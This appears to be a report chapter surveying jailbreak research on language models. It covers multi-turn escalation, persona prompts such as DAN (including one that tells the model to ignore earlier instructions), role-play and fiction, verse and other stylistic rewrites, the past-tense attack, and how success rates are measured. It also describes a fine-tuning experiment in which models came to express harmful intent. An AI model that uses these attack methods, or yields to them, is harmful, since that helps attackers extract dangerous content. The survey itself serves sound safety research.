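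OpenAI later said an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further training to recognise risk that emerges gradually. In difficult test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so readers cannot tell from these figures how often the model still fails.

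OpenAI also introduced short notes that carry safety concerns from one conversation to another, which addresses part of the problem of requests split across conversations. Users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without the notes, which suggests that the notes did little to worsen ordinary conversations. But the work covers only self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

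*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) reports the longest test of persistence. For each of three open models, the largest of which was Gemma 4 26B, a second copy of the model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful request. One request was for specialised medical advice and the other was about building weapons. Across the models and requests, 85% to 100% of first answers were safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth answers and 15% to 44% of fifty-first answers.

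According to the classifier that graded both sides, the simulated user's messages generally became milder while the model's answers became less safe. Salmani and Lewis think that earlier demands and concessions remain in the context and influence later answers, which fits the results from Crescendo. But a mildly worded message can still ask the model to continue something harmful, and the classifier may have missed that. The experiment also had no control in which the model had a long, harmless conversation before receiving the harmful request, so it cannot separate the effect of the conversation's length from the effect of its content.

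*TAF-MED* (2026) suggests that content matters. In 4,000 conversations with users who said they intended to treat themselves medically, the share of unsafe answers rose from 26.4% at the first answer to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. Of the conversations that began with a safe answer, 61.4% later included an unsafe one. The improvement at the third answer would be unexpected if length alone weakened the safeguards. The type of follow-up also made a large difference. Among conversations that started safely, questions about what other people do drew unsafe second answers 79.9% of the time, compared with 21.5% for questions about obtaining a medicine. The models may have detected the risk more easily in the second kind.

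Short tests would miss many of these failures. Of 16 unsafe agent runs that *BLINDSPOT* examines, none had failed by the fourth turn, and only half had by the eleventh.

### Gradual steps or extra attempts?

Each message in a long conversation also gives an attacker another attempt, and most automated attacks retry after a refusal. Some of the success of multi-turn attacks may therefore have little to do with gradual steps.

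In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) reran five multi-turn attacks, including Crescendo, with equal limits on turns, retries and strategies. Some attacks lost much of their advantage, and the ranking also changed substantially with the choice of judge. Repeatedly sampling from one fixed strategy could work about as well as more elaborate ways of inventing new ones. These results show that published rankings of the attacks partly reflect how many tries each one had. They do not show that single messages would work as well, because all five attacks were multi-turn.

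The 2024 Crescendo figures allow a rough comparison with single-turn attacks such as many-shot jailbreaking, which fills one long message with examples of harmful requests and compliant answers. Against Gemini Pro, Crescendo's average success rate was 47 points higher than many-shot's, but the lead shrank to 12 points when a request counted as broken if any of ten tries worked. Against GPT-4, the lead shrank from 19 points to 12. Extra tries also narrowed Crescendo's lead over PAIR, another single-turn attack, on Gemini Pro, but widened it from 16 points to 22 on GPT-4. Some narrowing is inevitable when one attack is already close to 100%, but retries clearly made up for some of the single-turn attacks' weakness.

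Li, Wulianghai and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the steps themselves matter. In controlled tests that matched increases in context length and in the number of queries, they found that success depended more on how deliberately the attacker organised the requests. If that is right, neither conversation length nor persistence fully explains why gradual attacks work.

Step-by-step attacks seem to work partly because the attacker can react to the model's answers. In Russinovich and colleagues' comparison, an attack whose messages were all written in advance succeeded in 35.6% of runs against GPT-4, slightly less often than either PAIR or many-shot jailbreaking. Crescendo, in which each message responds to the model's last answer, succeeded in 56.2%. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that how the messages were written accounted for most of the variation between attacks. They built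 their strongest attack from parts of Crescendo and X-Teaming, the only two of the five attacks whose messages were written during the conversation, and it outperformed both on 19 of 21 models.

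## Role-play and fiction

In Cisco's multi-turn tests of commercial models, role-play succeeded more often than gradual escalation. It also works in a single message, and it has two main forms. In one, the user gives the model another identity, usually a character who supposedly has no rules, and puts the harmful request to that character. In the other, the user places the request inside a story, a game or a simulation. Giarrusso and colleagues treat these as separate techniques in one family, along with a third in which the user presents the request as academic research or a controlled experiment.

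Role-play can bring a chat model's instruction-following into conflict with its safety training. People often ask a model to be a patient tutor or a grumpy pirate, and a model trained to follow instructions learns to stay in character. If the character would answer a harmful question, the model must either break character or go against its safety training. Attackers write persona prompts to make breaking character seem like the worse failure.

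Fiction relies more on the model's skill as a writer. A thriller may need a criminal who sounds competent, and a model trained to write convincing scenes will tend to supply some technical detail. If that detail includes accurate instructions, they are as usable in a story as in a direct answer. The model may refuse a direct question but fail to recognise the same request when one character explains the answer to another, which would be mismatched generalization.

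Most role-play requests are legitimate, so a model trained to refuse all role-play would reject many harmless requests. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that one public collection of 166 ChatGPT prompts, with roles such as translator and storyteller, contained only two jailbreaks. In the paper's own, much larger collection, most jailbreaks closely resembled ordinary prompts about games and stories. A filter based only on subject matter would therefore also block many harmless prompts.

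### "Do Anything Now"

The best-known persona prompt is "Do Anything Now", or DAN. An electrical engineering student wrote it to make ChatGPT play a character who could ignore OpenAI's restrictions, and posted it on Reddit in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release. In an interview for *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023), the student said the prompt took about an hour and a half of testing. Other Reddit users were making deliberately "evil" versions of ChatGPT, but the student meant DAN to be neutral and thought the restrictions blocked some content they shouldn't have.

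Dozens of users took up the idea, and some wrote their own versions. One version threatened the character with death if it went back to behaving like ordinary ChatGPT, which gave the character a reason to keep complying. Some of the responses were funny, such as DAN's claim that it could access human thoughts, while others endorsed violence and discrimination. OpenAI adjusted its safeguards as new versions appeared.

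Between December 2022 and December 2023, Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They counted 1,405 of them, or 9.28%, as jailbreaks, mostly because the people who posted them had labelled them that way. The researchers deliberately included jailbreak forums, so this percentage does not show how common jailbreaks were in general. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once, which suggests that most jailbreak writers were amateurs.

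The researchers grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording and tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups. DAN and its close variants formed the earliest and most widespread group. Another group had two characters, the second of whom contradicted the first. Others set up a fictional world or asked for the answer as a narrative. The test used 390 questions from 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, with these results:

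| Model (2023 versions) | Plain questions | Average jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly 7B | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |

The baselines are high because the restricted subjects included legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, which the models often discussed even without a jailbreak. The average jailbreak reduced GPT-3.5's compliance on lobbying from 96.7% to 89.6%, but raised it on illegal activity from 5.3% to 51.7%. The overall averages therefore understate how much these prompts increased compliance with requests that the model normally refused.

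Prompts from two groups worked at least 98.9% of the time against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One group's prompts called for profanity in every sentence. The other group's prompts combined a persona with several other tricks, such as claiming special access and telling the model to ignore earlier instructions, so their success can't be credited to role-play alone. Longer prompts did not reliably work better.

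The jailbreak prompts' average success rate against GPT-3.5 barely changed between the March and June 2023 versions, then fell to 10.3% in the November version. By then, the oldest of the strongest prompts had been online for more than 240 days. The November version still answered about 41% of the questions when they were asked without a jailbreak, so it had not become more cautious about the questions themselves. However, it refused many of the old jailbreaks even when the attached question was simple arithmetic. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the prompts. The refusals were fairly easy to evade, since changing about a tenth of the words raised the best success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%.

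*Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade-Montixi et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to invent a suitable character for each kind of harm. This raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.23% to 42.48% for GPT-4 and from 1.40% to 61.03% for Claude 2.

### The assistant is a character too

Persona prompts may work partly because the model is already playing a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this view in *The Persona Selection Model* and credit it to earlier writers. Pretraining requires a model to continue text in many voices, so it must represent what each real or fictional person would plausibly say next. A developer can then get a rudimentary assistant without further training by writing the start of a dialogue between a user and a helpful "Assistant" and letting the model continue it. Anthropic describes the assistant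 at this stage as "pure roleplay".

On this view, later training refines the assistant's character but leaves the model able to play others. Refusing harmful requests is one of the assistant's traits, so a model playing a different character may not refuse them.

Some of the best evidence comes from a fine-tuning experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming tasks. The models began to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. This did not happen when the training examples contained the same code but the user had explicitly asked for it to be insecure. Marks and colleagues argue that the code changes the model's picture of the assistant, because someone who secretly inserts security flaws is probably malicious, while someone who inserts them on request is just following instructions.

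Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour this view explains. The view doesn't predict that every change of character will lead to harmful answers, since many characters would refuse to help with a crime.

### An "assistant axis" inside three models

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026) looked for the assistant character in the internal activity of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. (Lindsey, one of the colleagues, also co-wrote the persona selection essay, so the two are not independent.) The researchers instructed each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions in each. Another model removed the answers that did not take on the role. The researchers then averaged the activity behind the remaining answers to get a pattern for each role, and did the same for answers the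 model gave as itself.

In all three models, the main difference between the roles ran from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The default assistant sat close to the professional end. The researchers used this finding to define a single direction:

assistant axis = average activity as the assistant − average activity in the other roles

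When two models that had only been through pretraining were pushed along this axis, their descriptions of themselves shifted towards helpful human roles such as therapist and consultant. This fits the view that the assistant is built from characters the model had learned in pretraining.

Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns to find out what moves a model away from the assistant end. Help with coding and writing kept all three models close to their usual position. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them much further away, even though the simulated users were not attempting jailbreaks. Among single messages, technical questions and requests for edits kept a model near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures, demands that it describe its own experience and requests to write in a particular voice moved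 it away.

A model's position depended mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. This is another reason to doubt that a conversation's length alone weakens safeguards, although each message also depended on earlier ones.

A model's distance from the assistant only partly explains its harmful answers. When the researchers assigned a role in one message and asked a harmful question in the next, the model's position after the first message correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave any.

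### Holding the model near the assistant

Lu and colleagues then tried to limit the movement with a method called activation capping. As the model writes, the method measures its position on the axis and corrects it if it falls below a set minimum:

new activity = h + max(τ − p, 0) × v

Here, h is the model's activity at one layer of the network, v is the assistant axis (scaled to length one), p is the position of h along that axis, and τ is the minimum allowed position. If the minimum is 5, a position of 3 is raised to 5, while a position of 7 stays the same. The researchers had to apply the minimum at several layers at once to get a useful effect.

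They tested it with 1,100 combinations of persona and question from Shah and colleagues' work. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when asked the questions without a persona. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, without lowering their overall scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

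A 60% cut would still leave rates in that range at about 26% to 35%. The researchers also chose the cap by comparing many settings on these same kinds of test, so it might work less well against new attacks. None of the three models was a frontier model or used reasoning in the tests, and Lu and colleagues say putting the method into products remains an open challenge.

The low baselines also need careful interpretation, because some of the questions are harmless on their own. One of Shah and colleagues' examples asks about the roles of men and women in society. A model would normally answer harmlessly, but one playing a bigot may produce a sexist speech. In such cases, the persona changes the answer without having to overcome a refusal. Shah and colleagues' success rates were highest for promoting xenophobia, disinformation and sexism, where the harm lies in the opinions the character expresses.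 Their results are weaker evidence that a persona can extract dangerous technical information, although the question set also included plainly criminal requests.

Capping did not stop the models from playing roles. In one conversation, a user asked Qwen to play an information broker who dealt in insider trading. The capped model played the broker, but it either suggested legal alternatives or refused the unethical requests. This is roughly what a developer would want, since ordinary users could still include villains in their role-play.

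### What the drunken-text study shows

*In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities* (Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere, 2026), a study led by the University of New South Wales, tested a character who is reckless rather than free of rules. The researchers made models write like drunk people in three ways: telling them to act drunk, fine-tuning them on messages from people who were apparently drunk, and using reinforcement learning to reward drunken-sounding text. The roughly 57,000 training messages came from Reddit and a website for embarrassing texts. The researchers then gave each version 100 harmful requests.

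As a control, they fine-tuned the open models on ordinary dialogue with added typing errors. The attack success rates for prompting and fine-tuning were:

| Model | Told to act drunk | Fine-tuned on drunken texts | Fine-tuned on ordinary texts with typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 45% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 21% | 41% | not tested |
| Llama 2 7B | 31% | 51% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 63% | 50% |
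| Mistral 7B | 90% | 74% | 85% |

A control experiment by Shetty and colleagues casts doubt on their conclusion that surface style alone does not explain the harmful answers. Ordinary texts with typos caused most of the damage that drunken texts caused in the two Llama models, and more in Mistral. With only 100 requests, chance could account for some of the 11- and 13-point gaps. Prompting gave similarly mixed results. Telling the model just to make typing mistakes worked better than telling it to act drunk for Llama 2 (44% against 31%), but worse for GPT-3.5 (26% against 45%).

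The fine-tuning results are weak evidence about role-play as a jailbreak. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, which a chat app user cannot do, and earlier studies found that further training on harmless material can weaken safety. Drunken texts may teach a model that its character is reckless, as the persona view suggests, but typing errors in ordinary dialogue should not have that effect.

The prompt to act drunk is role-play, and its results are more relevant here. It got harmful answers from every model without any claim that the character had no rules. But the grader accepted any answer that seemed willing and gave some related information, so the rates probably overstate how much useful help an attacker would get.

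### Which role-play prompts still work

Shetty and colleagues also report that a famous handwritten persona prompt, which casts the model as an amoral character, succeeded 0% of the time against Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which had refused most of the prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection. The instruction to act drunk worked against that version 45% of the time. Blocking well-known personas evidently did not protect the model from an unfamiliar one.

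None of the studies covered here tests the old prompts on the leading models of 2026. The prompts would probably fail, since they were already failing in 2023 and developers have had years to train against the published texts. A character who openly has no rules is also an obvious warning sign.

Less obvious characters may still work. Shah and colleagues' personas had jobs and opinions suited to the request, and most attempts succeeded when Lu and colleagues tested them on models from 2024 and 2025. But Lu and colleagues put the personas in the system prompt, which users of a chat app usually cannot edit, and the models had no external filters.

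The best recent evidence on commercial models is Cisco's average success rate of 29.89% for multi-turn role-play, measured without product filters. Because the models differ so much in strength, the average is a poor guide to the best-defended ones. It also combines personas with fictional scenes, so it cannot show whether fictional scenes now work better. Some attackers hide the request in the form of a traditional tale, which makes literary style part of the attack.

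## Verse and other unusual styles

Researchers have got past refusals by putting harmful requests into codes, rarely used languages, scientific jargon and pictures made of keyboard characters. They usually attribute the success of these attacks to mismatched generalization, since safety training mostly covers plain prose. In November 2025 researchers added verse to these methods, and it drew wide press coverage, partly because it takes no technical skill.

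Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested verse in two ways in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They work at Icaro Lab, a collaboration between Sapienza University of Rome and the AI company DexAI. They first wrote 20 poems in English and Italian. Eight concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards, six concerned cyberattacks, and the rest concerned manipulation or AI systems escaping human control. Each poem sets a short metaphorical scene and ends with one explicit instruction. The only example in the paper is a harmless stand-in about a baker who guards a secret oven, and it ends with a request for how to make a layered cake.

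The researchers sent each poem once to 25 models from nine providers, and 62% of the responses were unsafe. The paper does not report how the models answered the same 20 requests in prose, so this figure has no baseline. The researchers also call the poems the "Top 20" in the results table, so they may have picked them from a larger set.

Their larger experiment does have a baseline. It used 1,200 English test requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark published by MLCommons. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, rewrote each request as verse, with five of the handwritten poems as examples of style. The share of unsafe responses rose from 8.08% to 43.07%, but the size of the increase depended heavily on the provider:

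| Provider (models tested) | Plain requests | In verse | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (3) | 9.90% | 72.04% | +62 |
| Google (3) | 8.86% | 65.76% | +57 |
| Qwen (2) | 6.32% | 62.20% | +56 |
| Mistral AI (3) | 21.89% | 70.65% | +49 |
| Moonshot AI (2) | 6.05% | 52.20% | +46 |
| Meta (2) | 8.32% | 46.51% | +38 |
| xAI (2) | 11.88% | 34.99% | +23 |
| OpenAI (5) | 1.76% | 8.71% | +7 |
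| Anthropic (3) | 2.11% | 5.24% | +3 |

In DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025), co-author Federico Pierucci concluded from the higher success rate of the handwritten poems that people apparently still write better poetry than machines. In eWeek's *AI's Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks*, Bisconti similarly suggested that the results might be understated "because we are bad poets". They may be right, but the 62% for handwritten poems and the 43% for machine-written ones come from different sets of requests, so the gap is weak evidence of who writes better poems.

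### Is verse a universal jailbreak?

Verse is a universal jailbreak for most of the 25 models, in the usual sense that it works across many harmful requests. Averaged over all 25 models, the rate of unsafe responses rose for each of the benchmark's 12 kinds of harm, by between 25 percentage points (sexual content) and 45 percentage points (privacy).

However, the handwritten poems did not work on every model, although the word "universal" can suggest that verse does, and many readers will have taken it that way. WIRED's *Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon* (2025) reported that the method worked on all 25 models, with varying success. But GPT-5 nano gave safe responses to all 20 handwritten poems, GPT-5 mini failed on one, and GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on two each. In the larger experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly safer in verse, with its rate of unsafe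 responses falling from 2.27% to 0.60%, or from about 27 responses to about seven.

The rate of unsafe responses also varied among OpenAI's models, which averaged 8.71%. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b gave unsafe responses to 23.26% of the poems, while the three GPT-5 models averaged 3.8%, up from 1.4% for plain requests.

GPT-5's rate stayed low, but it rose more than fivefold, from 1.10% to 6.14%, which is about the same relative increase as across all 25 models. A 6% rate may be enough for someone who needs only one answer and can write several poems. The paper's most quoted figure, an increase of up to 18 times, fits only Qwen3 Max, whose rate went from 2.93% to 55.44%.

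In a later paper, the same lab defines "universal" as achieving a non-trivial success rate in every model family without adapting the attack to each one. Whether the 5.24% success rate on Anthropic's models counts as non-trivial is a judgment call. Calling a method universal is misleading without adding that it rarely succeeded against the best-defended models.

Bisconti and colleagues also suggest that smaller models resist verse better, perhaps because they fail to decode the metaphors. This holds within the GPT-5 family but not in some other families the paper tested. The smaller gpt-oss model did much worse than the larger one (23.26% against 8.94%), as did the smaller Qwen model (69.05% against 55.44%), and the three Gemini 2.5 models were within two points of each other. Results differed far more by provider than by size.

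### Tales, theology and bureaucratic prose

The lab's follow-up studies moved beyond verse. For *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 short cyberpunk stories, each with a harmful procedure embedded in the plot. They then asked models to analyze each story's structure using a scheme that the folklorist Vladimir Propp devised for Russian folktales. A thorough analysis would spell out the procedure.

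Across 26 models (the original 25 and Gemini 3 Pro), 71.3% of the responses were unsafe. Rates ranged from 33% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3 Max and Llama 4 Scout. GPT-5 nano, which had resisted all 20 handwritten poems, gave unsafe responses 38% of the time. Success rates were 95.0% for manipulation and 89.7% for cyberattacks, but 51.5% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards.

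These figures are harder to interpret than those for verse. The paper's captions don't make clear whether the 71.3% covers all 40 tales or only the ten that worked best, and there is no baseline in plain prose. The stories already contain some of the harmful material, so an unsafe response may partly repeat what the user supplied. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how much new help an attacker would get.

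When they refused, even the more resistant models rarely identified the hidden content as the problem. Bisconti and colleagues suspect that these models were cautious about an odd prompt and had not recognised the attack.

In April 2026, the lab published a larger, automated test in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a language model rewrite AILuminate requests in five styles and sent them to 31 models. The styles were cyberpunk tales, dense bureaucratic language, fragmented texts that the reader must piece together, archaic theological debate and stream-of-consciousness memoir. The models gave unsafe responses to 3.84% of the plain requests. For the rewritten requests, the rate ranged from 36.83% for stream of consciousness to 64.68% for theological debate.

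The benchmark does not isolate the effect of style, because every rewritten request also includes an interpretive task, such as translating the bureaucratic text or resolving the theological dispute. The researchers added these tasks to create competing objectives. A model may therefore give a harmful answer because it fails to recognise the request in its new style, because it focuses on the task, or for both reasons.

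Five models took part in both this benchmark and the 1,200-request verse experiment, which gives a rough idea of what the task adds:

| Model | Plain requests (verse study) | Verse | Five styles plus a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 25.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.8% | 8.9% | 55.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.9% | 23.3% | 59.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 43.4% | 63.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.5% | 49.6% | 61.5% |

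All five models did worse on the benchmark, and Claude Haiku 4.5 went from almost never failing to failing a quarter of the time. Some of the gap may come from the grading, since Galisai and colleagues told their judges to mark a response as unsafe when in doubt. But the same judges marked only about 3% of the Anthropic models' responses to plain requests as unsafe, so strict grading probably does not explain most of the gap. The styles also differ from verse. Even so, the comparison suggests that giving a model a respectable task can matter more than unusual wording, at least for models that resist verse well.

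Providers still differed widely in this benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 9.2% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 15.6%, compared with 30.2% for GPT-5.4 and 73.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On requests about indiscriminate weapons, the two newer Claude models gave no unsafe responses, while GPT-5.4 gave them 24.4% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 61.4%.

### Is it the style or the vocabulary?

Icaro Lab's first explanations for the effect of verse were mostly metaphors. The researchers told WIRED to imagine a model's internal representations as a map with alarms in certain regions, and a poem as a route that happens to avoid them. This describes mismatched generalization but does not identify which features of a poem help it avoid the alarms. In December 2025, Pierucci told DW that the team was still trying to find out whether the verse, the rhyme or the metaphor was mainly responsible.

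Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, tried to answer this by breaking poems down into their elements. They used one open model, Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning switched off. Verse raised its rate of unsafe responses from 10.44% to 46.92%, which is a typical effect.

The researchers selected 30 pairs of requests, each pair consisting of a prose version and a verse version. They removed one poetic device at a time from poems that had drawn unsafe responses, and added the same device to prose that had drawn safe ones. The devices included alliteration, rhyme, metre, unusual word order and imagery. On average, a single change altered the outcome in about 16% of cases, in both directions, and no device was consistently necessary or sufficient. In one example, a poem kept drawing unsafe responses until the researchers had removed nearly all of its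 devices.

The paper reports no control showing how often an equally large but unpoetic edit would change the outcome, which makes the 16% hard to interpret. Meincke and colleagues' control prompts showed that models can be very sensitive to incidental wording.

The results for rhyme point instead to word choice. Removing rhyme led to refusals for five of the 30 poems, and adding it to prose turned seven of 30 refusals into unsafe responses. When the researchers examined those seven cases, they concluded that rhyme was not the cause, because they had replaced alarming words with milder synonyms to make the lines rhyme.

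They then tested vocabulary directly. In one version, they moved the explicit harmful terms from the prose into the poems. In another, they substituted fairly neutral words. Only moving the harmful terms consistently affected safety. The paper gives no numbers for this test, although it is probably the most informative one in the study.

If the result holds up, much of poetry's apparent effect comes from its vocabulary. Poets tend to replace blunt words with images, so verse is a natural way for an attacker to avoid the words that trigger refusals. Sorokoletova and colleagues attribute the jailbreaks to both the loss of alarming words and an accumulation of stylistic irregularities. Their evidence for the accumulation is weaker, since it rests mainly on a few worked examples and the fact that no single device explains the results.

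The poems differed from the prose requests in two other ways that make the effect of verse harder to isolate. They were 3.3 times as long on average. The rewriting instructions, printed in the 2026 paper, also required DeepSeek-R1 to disguise the original request and make the poem ask for practical guidance, whereas the 2025 paper had described the rewriting as a faithful change of form that did not enrich the harmful content. If a poem asked for practical steps and the plain request did not, the rate of unsafe responses could rise even if verse itself had no effect.

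A smaller set of 20 poems, each matched with a prose version, adds to the doubt. It covered the same four areas of risk as the handwritten poems, and people rather than models labelled the responses. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe responses to seven of the poems and six of the prose versions. Twenty pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but this difference is much smaller than the increase in the automated experiment.

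### What attention patterns add

Sorokoletova and colleagues also measured the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much it draws on each earlier piece of text as it writes the next one. They recorded attention during the first 50 pieces of every response and condensed it into 72 numbers. These measured how strongly different groups of layers attended to different parts of the prompt, such as figurative language, technical terms and punctuation, at three stages of the response.

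A simple classifier using these numbers distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Similar classifiers predicted whether a response would be unsafe with 67.3% accuracy for prose and 65.8% for verse, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that the model reliably detects poetic form, but that whatever determines its refusals is largely separate.

The near-perfect score for telling verse from prose deserves less weight than it might seem to, because the poems were much longer and the 72 numbers tracked figurative language and line breaks separately. One could probably tell a poem from a prose request using those labels alone, without learning much about the model. The poor prediction of safety is more informative, because it suggests that attention, at least when summarised this way, contains little information about the decision to refuse. That decision may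 depend more on other parts of the network.

The study is considerably limited because it tested only one fairly small model, without reasoning, and used only 30 pairs to test poetic devices. The researchers expect the mechanism to be similar in other models because the attack transfers between them, but they did not test this. Repeating the vocabulary test on a model that resists verse, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, would be particularly useful.

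### The past-tense attack

An older attack suggests that vocabulary alone cannot explain why these attacks work. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion rephrased harmful requests as questions about how people did the same thing in the past. With up to 20 rewordings per request, the success rate against GPT-4o rose from 1% to 88%.

Changing a request's tense can leave the alarming words in place, so a model that refused purely because of those words should have kept refusing. But the change can also make the request look like a question about history. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the future tense worked less well, which supports this explanation. The 88% success rate allowed for repeated attempts, whereas each of the 1,200 poems was tried only once. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4o is an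 old model and developers can train against a pattern this simple.

### Withheld poems, model judges and missing filters

The linguist João Queiroz accepts that verse exposes a real weakness but criticises how Icaro Lab measured it. In *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, Queiroz (2025) objects that the lab withheld its poems, used language models both to write verse and to judge responses, and did not separate the effect of verse from that of complexity or novelty. Queiroz also notes the lack of independent replication and of tests in languages such as Portuguese.

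The researchers told WIRED that the poems were too dangerous to publish, and that writing them is "probably easier than one might think". The lab offers to consider requests for access to the tales case by case. Withholding the poems is a serious problem for the 62% figure, because nobody outside the lab can check it without them. It matters less for the automated experiment, because the plain requests come from a public benchmark and another team could write its own verse. But none of the studies covered here does this. The work on verse, the tales, the humanities benchmark and the analysis of Qwen3-14B all come from the same lab.

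The concern about judges is also reasonable. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the 1,200 poems, and it was also one of the three judges and one of the models tested. People checked 600 of roughly 60,000 responses, which is 1%, although the paper's introduction says 5%. Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement between people and the model judges but give no figure. They acknowledge that model judges tend to overcount unsafe responses, but argue that their own rates are probably a lower bound because their grading was conservative. This argument is not very convincing without the agreement figures.

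Even so, grading errors are unlikely to explain most of the 35-point increase. A general tendency to overcount would also have inflated the baseline, which was only 8%. For Qwen3-14B, Sorokoletova and colleagues had people check every response and still found a 36-point increase. Grading errors are a bigger worry for OpenAI and Anthropic models, where the differences were only a few points.

The results apply less directly to ordinary users because the tests did not include product filters. Bisconti and colleagues tested the models through programming interfaces with the providers' default safety settings, and say that additional filters might reduce the effect. The study did not test the ChatGPT app, although WIRED opened its article by telling readers that a poem could get ChatGPT to help them build a nuclear bomb. GPT-5 gave unsafe responses to only two of the 20 handwritten poems, and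 the paper does not specify the subjects of those two. As with gradual requests, an output filter may still catch the answer.

But a finished product is not necessarily safer. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), which was not about verse, found that the protections companies add to consumer products can make a real difference. Yet the most permissive system in the audit was a consumer product that gave harmful responses about two-thirds of the time.

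### Newer models

The evidence on verse covers models only up to 2025. The humanities benchmark extends to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none of its five styles is verse. None of these studies covers models released later in 2026.

In The Irish Times' *Fooling AI with poetry* (2026), Bisconti said that poetry is just one example of how an attacker can rewrite a prompt "in nearly any stylistic way you want" and get past the guardrails. The benchmark supports this claim for many models, including some leading ones in early 2026. The claim is too broad for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave safe responses to more than 90% of the restyled requests even with the added tasks.

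## What attack success rates show about products in use

An attack success rate depends on the test as well as the model. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed more than 90% of the time in Icaro Lab's benchmark, but the rate could be different for an attacker using the Claude app. The app may have filters that the test lacked, the attacker can try again, and an unsafe response may still be useless.

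The choice of requests alone can change the measured success rate several-fold. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of requests about weapons and 40% of requests for insults. A test with equal numbers of each gives a rate of 21%, while a test with nine weapons requests for every insult gives 5.8%. Shen and colleagues' 2023 test also mixed different kinds of requests, including political lobbying and illegal activity.

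The attack success rate depends just as much on what the judge counts as a success. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 requests, answers 30 vaguely, answers 20 in detail but wrongly, and answers 10 in detail and correctly. The success rate is 60% if the judge counts every response that isn't a refusal, 30% if it counts only detailed answers, and 10% if it counts only answers that are both detailed and correct.

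### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40% over 10 independent attempts and about 92% over 50. Even at 1% per attempt, the chance over 50 attempts is about 39%. A low success rate for single attempts is therefore little reassurance if users can retry freely.

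Attempts are often not independent, though, mainly because some requests are harder than others. A 5% success rate could mean that the model always answers one request in 20 and never answers the rest, in which case retrying adds nothing. Real results tend to fall between this extreme and full independence. In Russinovich and colleagues' 2024 tests, the automated attack PAIR succeeded in 40% of attempts against GPT-4. If the attempts had been independent, ten tries per request would have succeeded on 99.4% of requests, but they succeeded on only about 76%.

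The true figure can be higher or lower than the formula predicts, depending on what the attacker does. Someone who learns from each refusal does better, while someone who resends the same prompt may get the same refusal. A provider can also suspend the attacker's account, which ends the series unless they open another.

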